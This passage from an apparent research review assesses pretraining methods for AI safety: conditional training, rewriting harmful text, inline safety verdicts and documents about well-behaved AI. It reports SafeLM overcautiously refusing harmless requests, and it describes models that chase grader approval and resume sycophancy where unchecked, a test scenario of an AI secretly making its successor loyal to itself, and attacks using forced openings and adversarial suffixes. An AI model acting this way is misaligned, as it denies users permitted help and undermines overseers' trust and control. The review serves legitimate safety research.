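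The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn to try to please human labellers. It also tested unfinished versions of o3, not the released model. But the same method gave a consistent result for models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one question of coding style, the grader's average influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

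Reward-seeking would make the other faults in this section harder to fix. If a developer penalises sycophantic answers, a model that aims for accuracy and one that aims for the grader's approval will both stop giving them. The second may start again wherever it predicts nobody is checking, or that the grader prefers flattery. More varied training doesn't necessarily help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a high reward in the new situations too.

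## Moving some of the judgements into pretraining

Developers can also put some of the judgements into the pretraining text, so there is less to correct afterwards. The main argument for this is that further training can easily undo corrections made after pretraining. Even training a safe model on harmless data often makes it comply with a larger share of harmful requests.

### Do models drift back?

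Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation. They compare a model to a chain of springs, with one spring for each dataset it has trained on. When something pulls on the chain, a stiff spring stretches less than a soft one, and a large dataset behaves like a stiff spring:

size of dataset × change in KL divergence from it ≈ the same for every dataset

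The K2 Team used about 50 times as much text for next-token training as for SFT. If the rule held exactly, a little further training would worsen K2-Horizon's fit to the SFT data about 50 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. The model would then seem to return to its pretrained habits, a tendency Ji and colleagues call *elasticity*.

They prove a version of the rule, but only for a simplified model that trains on all the datasets at once. In practice SFT comes last, and the order of training can matter a lot. The proof also assumes that the text follows a particular statistical pattern, which they list as its main limitation. The support for the rule therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

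In the first experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. Each copy answered new prompts. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. The later copies had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.096 down to 0.0002. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is, and the earlier copies may have written more predictable answers.

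In the second, they fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This shows that a few hundred bad examples can undo thousands of good ones. It is weaker evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, because the unsafe answers were also training them in that direction.

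So elasticity is plausible but not firmly proven. The fragility it is meant to explain is well established, though, and that is enough reason for developers to see what they can do during pretraining.

### Marking text as good or bad

A developer can write verdicts into the training text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called *conditional training*. A program scores every sentence and puts a special token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model then trains on all the sentences in the usual way, including the bad ones. When somebody uses the model, the software starts the text with the "good" token.

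In the earlier example, 60 documents said newcomers should be welcomed and 40 said they should be expelled. Suppose the program marks 95 per cent of the hostile sentences and 5 per cent of the friendly ones as bad. Then 57 friendly and 2 hostile sentences follow a "good" token, and 3 friendly and 38 hostile ones follow a "bad" token. The best prediction for "welcomed" is 0.97 after "good" and 0.07 after "bad". The loss formula is unchanged, but the verdict is now part of the context.

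Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. Programs supplied the scores, although the paper's title mentions human preferences. One estimated how toxic a sentence was, one looked for personal data, and one checked whether Python code followed the official style guide. The researchers compared conditional training with filtering and with three methods that change the loss. In *unlikelihood training*, for example, the loss for a token in a bad sentence is −ln(1 − p) instead of −ln p, so training makes that token less probable.

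Conditional training gave the best overall balance between preventing unwanted output and preserving general ability. The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining, and scores on language tests stayed about the same. Filtering was often nearly as good at preventing unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little to reduce personal data in the output or improve code style. None of the methods fully withstood deliberate attempts to provoke bad output. When InstructGPT wrote increasingly provocative prompts, the models' answers were still getting worse after ten rounds.

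The researchers also took ordinary models that had finished 50 or 90 per cent of their pretraining and introduced the feedback only for the rest. On personal data, these models scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, compared with 0.0013 for a model that had the feedback from the start (lower is better). After one round of provocative prompts, a model with late feedback did as badly as the model with early feedback did after ten rounds.

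The models that started earlier also received more feedback, on 3.3, 1.7 and 0.3 billion tokens respectively, so their better results could come from the amount of feedback rather than the early start. The researchers left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty because their attempts did worse than plain fine-tuning, so they also didn't compare conditional training with a working version of RLHF.

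### Rewriting harmful text

With conditional training, the model still trains on harmful text in its original form. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote much of that text instead. Two classifiers scored the web pages for harm from 0 to 5. When the scores differed, the researchers used the higher one, because they preferred false alarms to missed harmful pages. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens.

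A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote pages scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the danger. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a website's standard invitation to join the conversation. In the new version, a child asks about the postcard and a parent explains what lynching was. The worst pages, scored 4 or 5, became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The Llama model then turned these conversations into short articles with a moral lesson.

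The researchers also inserted a warning token at random positions in harmful text, about once every 20 tokens. When the model generated answers, a search program kept several possible continuations at each step, discarded the half in which the warning token was most likely to come next, and picked from the rest.

To test the models, Maini and colleagues gave them the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and then trained them on school mathematics problems. Before the mathematics, nearly all the models refused harmful requests. Afterwards they complied at these rates:

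| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens and the search program as well | 8.4% |

The second row fits the experiment with 4chan text, since a model that had read only safe pages was harder to keep safe. The moral lessons brought a further drop of about five points, but we can't tell how large their effect would be alone, because the researchers added each kind of text on top of the others. Timing made a large difference for the warning token. When it appeared only in instruction tuning, the model complied about 30 per cent of the time.

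The finished model, SafeLM, may be too cautious. Its makers found it more helpful than an ordinary model on harmless requests that look harmful. But *Beyond Safe Data*, by Li, Tang and colleagues (2026; not the Li who studied 4chan text), reports that it refused to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare and an advertisement for nappies. The paper promotes a rival method, but those refusals are hard to justify. SafeLM also followed only 13 per cent of precise instructions, such as "don't use commas", compared with 27 per cent for the paper's own ordinary model.

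Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same material to study timing. They trained models on safe pages alone, then added the rewritten pages and refusals after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the new material started after 20 or 60 per cent. After training on mathematics, starting at 20 per cent was best. With the search program, starting immediately was best, presumably because the model then had the most training in predicting the warning token.

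Starting earlier also means more safety text in total, but more of it didn't consistently make models safer, so timing itself seems to matter. The average score on seven ability tests was 37.2 per cent with the earliest start and between 35.6 and 36.7 per cent with the others. Sam and colleagues don't yet know why the best time differs. It is hard for a developer to choose a schedule because the right one depends on how the finished model will generate text, which may change after pretraining.

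### Regular safety reflections

Li and colleagues argue that even training only on safe text wouldn't prevent harmful answers, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. They built a small artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. In this world, saying that a drug causes heart failure counts as harmless, since patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug in reply to somebody who wants to cause heart failure counts as harmful.

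The researchers removed every harmful sentence and trained a small model on the rest. The model refused direct requests, but when the researchers supplied the first word of its answer, it gave the harmful information 31 per cent of the time, rising to 43 per cent after further training on harmless questions. It had evidently learned to reverse the facts that remained in its training text. Removing all mention of dangerous effects nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent.

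Their alternative is to make the model practise judging text as it goes along. A program cuts each document into passages of up to 100 words, breaking at the end of a sentence where possible. A classifier with 0.6 billion parameters judges each passage, and the program inserts the verdict after it, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe passage, the program also adds the end-of-text token so that the model learns to stop there. The researchers add the same kind of verdict to the answers in SFT, beginning with one on the user's request.

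In the artificial world, this reduced the two failure rates to 8 and 2 per cent with no loss of accuracy. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text and attacked them in two ways. In one, they forced the model to begin with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. In the other, a program searched for nonsense text that makes a model comply when added to a request. The table shows how often the models complied with the harmful request.

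| Where the verdicts appeared | Forced opening | Nonsense text |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.24% | 35.70% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% | 60.15% |
| SFT only | 17.68% | 7.41% |
| Both | 7.47% | 1.56% |

Most of the improvement came from SFT, so the case for changing pretraining is weaker than the paper's title implies. Still, adding the verdicts to pretraining more than halved the remaining failures. Adding them only to pretraining did not help against these attacks, because ordinary SFT then taught the model to answer without verdicts. Before SFT, the same pretraining had cut the share of harmful prompts the base model completed from 9.9 to 2.9 per cent, so the model had learned something useful that SFT did not preserve.

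General ability fell only slightly, from an average of 47.6 per cent on six tests for the ordinary model to 46.8. But the classifier wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of safe test answers, and it caught 91.3 per cent of unsafe ones. If 1 per cent of web passages are unsafe and the classifier does equally well on web text, it would flag about 4.5 per cent of all passages, and four in five of those would be harmless. Ordinary web pages are probably easier to judge than test answers, so it may make fewer mistakes there. The earlier results on toxicity filters suggest that such mistakes would be more common in text about some groups than others.

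The method also depends on who controls the model. After training on harmful answers, the model complied only 7 per cent of the time, but the developer had mixed in 30 of its own SFT examples and made every answer start with a verdict. Without those two measures, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out, it complied 79.5 per cent of the time.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Another approach keeps the harmful text and adds examples of good conduct. According to the persona selection model, a base model learns what an AI assistant is like from stories and articles about AI. If so, better examples should produce a better assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* describes the most direct test of this so far.

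The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One model trained on the ordinary text. For another, they filtered out text about AI and about menacing non-human minds, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The documents showing good behaviour often had the AI consider a harmful choice and explain why it rejected it.

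The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI has to design its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified or, in the misaligned option, secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. About 2,700 of the scenarios came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and for each of these the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

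All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. For the last column, each model had instructions to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining text | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | Post-trained, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
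| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples helped far more than filtering, and the benefit extended to the textbook scenarios. It also persisted after post-training, with 9 per cent against 34 per cent.

The third row is harder to explain, because bad examples made the base model slightly worse, at least on the article scenarios, but after post-training it was better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that, as in the 4chan experiment, a model that has learned a fault well is easier to steer away from it. But when they added the bad examples only during mid-training or at the end, the post-trained models picked the misaligned action 42 and 43 per cent of the time, more than the ordinary model. So if the explanation is right, it applies only to bad examples that come early.

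Adding good examples late also worked, which weakens the case for including them from the beginning. The researchers took the ordinary model after mid-training and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from the good documents. This base model chose the misaligned action 0.9 per cent of the time. After post-training the rate was 9 per cent, the same as for a model trained on 11 times as many good documents throughout. When the instructions didn't mention being helpful and harmless, the two models' rates were 15 and 13 per cent respectively. Adding the documents only during mid-training worked less well, with rates of 14 per cent when the instructions mentioned being helpful and harmless and 24 per cent when they didn't. Nobody has explained why this worked less well than adding them even later.

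The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49 per cent for the ordinary model to 45 for the model given good examples throughout training and 47 for the one given them late. Bad examples throughout training also lowered the average, to 46, so the drop may not be due to the content of the good ones. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, so a model that starts out well behaved can still become broadly hostile after training on a narrow task.

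### What the two-option test measures

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half of the time. The ordinary base model's 45 per cent is close to what we would expect from a model that had no preference between the actions or didn't understand the question, so it is weak evidence that stories about dangerous AI had made the model seek power. The 9 per cent is much further from chance, so the claim that good examples change a model's choices is better supported than the claim that ordinary web text does harm.

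The test was also close to the training material. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios and both options, and the documents covered most of the same situations. The textbook scenarios are a useful check, but the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar subjects. Less closely matched material helped much less. The researchers tried old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and nearly 29,000 generated stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. These stories spent many tokens on plot and scenery, so they may have contained less information about how an AI should act. Either way, the result suggests that the successful documents trained fairly specific choices more than good character in general.

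Picking an action from a list is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers acknowledge that their models were too small for realistic tests with tools. Most chatbots can identify which of the two options a safety researcher would prefer, and a model that gives graders the answers they like would pick that option too.

The result looks even less impressive next to those of other models. The standard post-trained versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters and none of these added documents, picked the misaligned action 8 and 13 per cent of the time, respectively, under the same helpful-assistant instructions. The comparison isn't exact, because the Olmo models are more capable and had more training, but ordinary methods can evidently reach a similar score on this test.

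### When each method is worth its cost

The price of scoring text depends mostly on the size of the classifier. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. If the classifier has s parameters and the model in training has m, then:

cost of scoring / cost of training ≈ s / (3 × m)

Scoring all the text with a 7-billion-parameter classifier, the size of the larger one that Maini and colleagues used, would take more computing than training their small model on it. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same scoring would add only about 3 per cent to the computing needed for training. The classifier for the safety reflections would add about 12 per cent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.3 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter one. Large developers therefore have enough computing for any of these methods, and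 other drawbacks matter more to them.

Pretraining is expensive to repeat. If a company changes its mind about what counts as harmful, it can redo SFT fairly cheaply, but verdicts spread across trillions of tokens are much harder to revise. It is also unclear how long any benefits last. The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and none of the models went through the long reinforcement learning that now takes up much of the biggest laboratories' computing.

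Marking text as good or bad makes most sense for faults that a program can recognise reliably, such as insults or leaked phone numbers. Korbak and colleagues mention later work in which marking only a fraction of the text was enough to reduce toxicity. The method suits a company that runs the model itself, because anyone with the weights can start a text with the "bad" token and get the model to produce the kind of text that was marked as bad.

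Rewriting takes more computing, since a model has to generate every new page. For SafeLM, writing 100 billion tokens would have taken roughly a quarter as much computing as the pretraining. Rewriting is worth considering when customers will fine-tune the model on their own harmless data, where the evidence for it is strongest, provided the developer also tests for needless refusals. Safety reflections are a reasonable choice for a company that controls fine-tuning and generation. It should try them in SFT first, because that alone brought most of the benefit. For a model that strangers can download and retrain on harmful answers, neither method is enough, and removing dangerous knowledge from the corpus is still the better protection.

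Adding documents about well-behaved AI late in pretraining is the easiest option to try. Training one of the models in *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $35,000, so training on the extra billion tokens would have cost about $60, plus the cost of writing the documents. A developer can train an existing base model on them, run realistic tests of the finished assistant, and go back to the earlier copy if the documents don't help.
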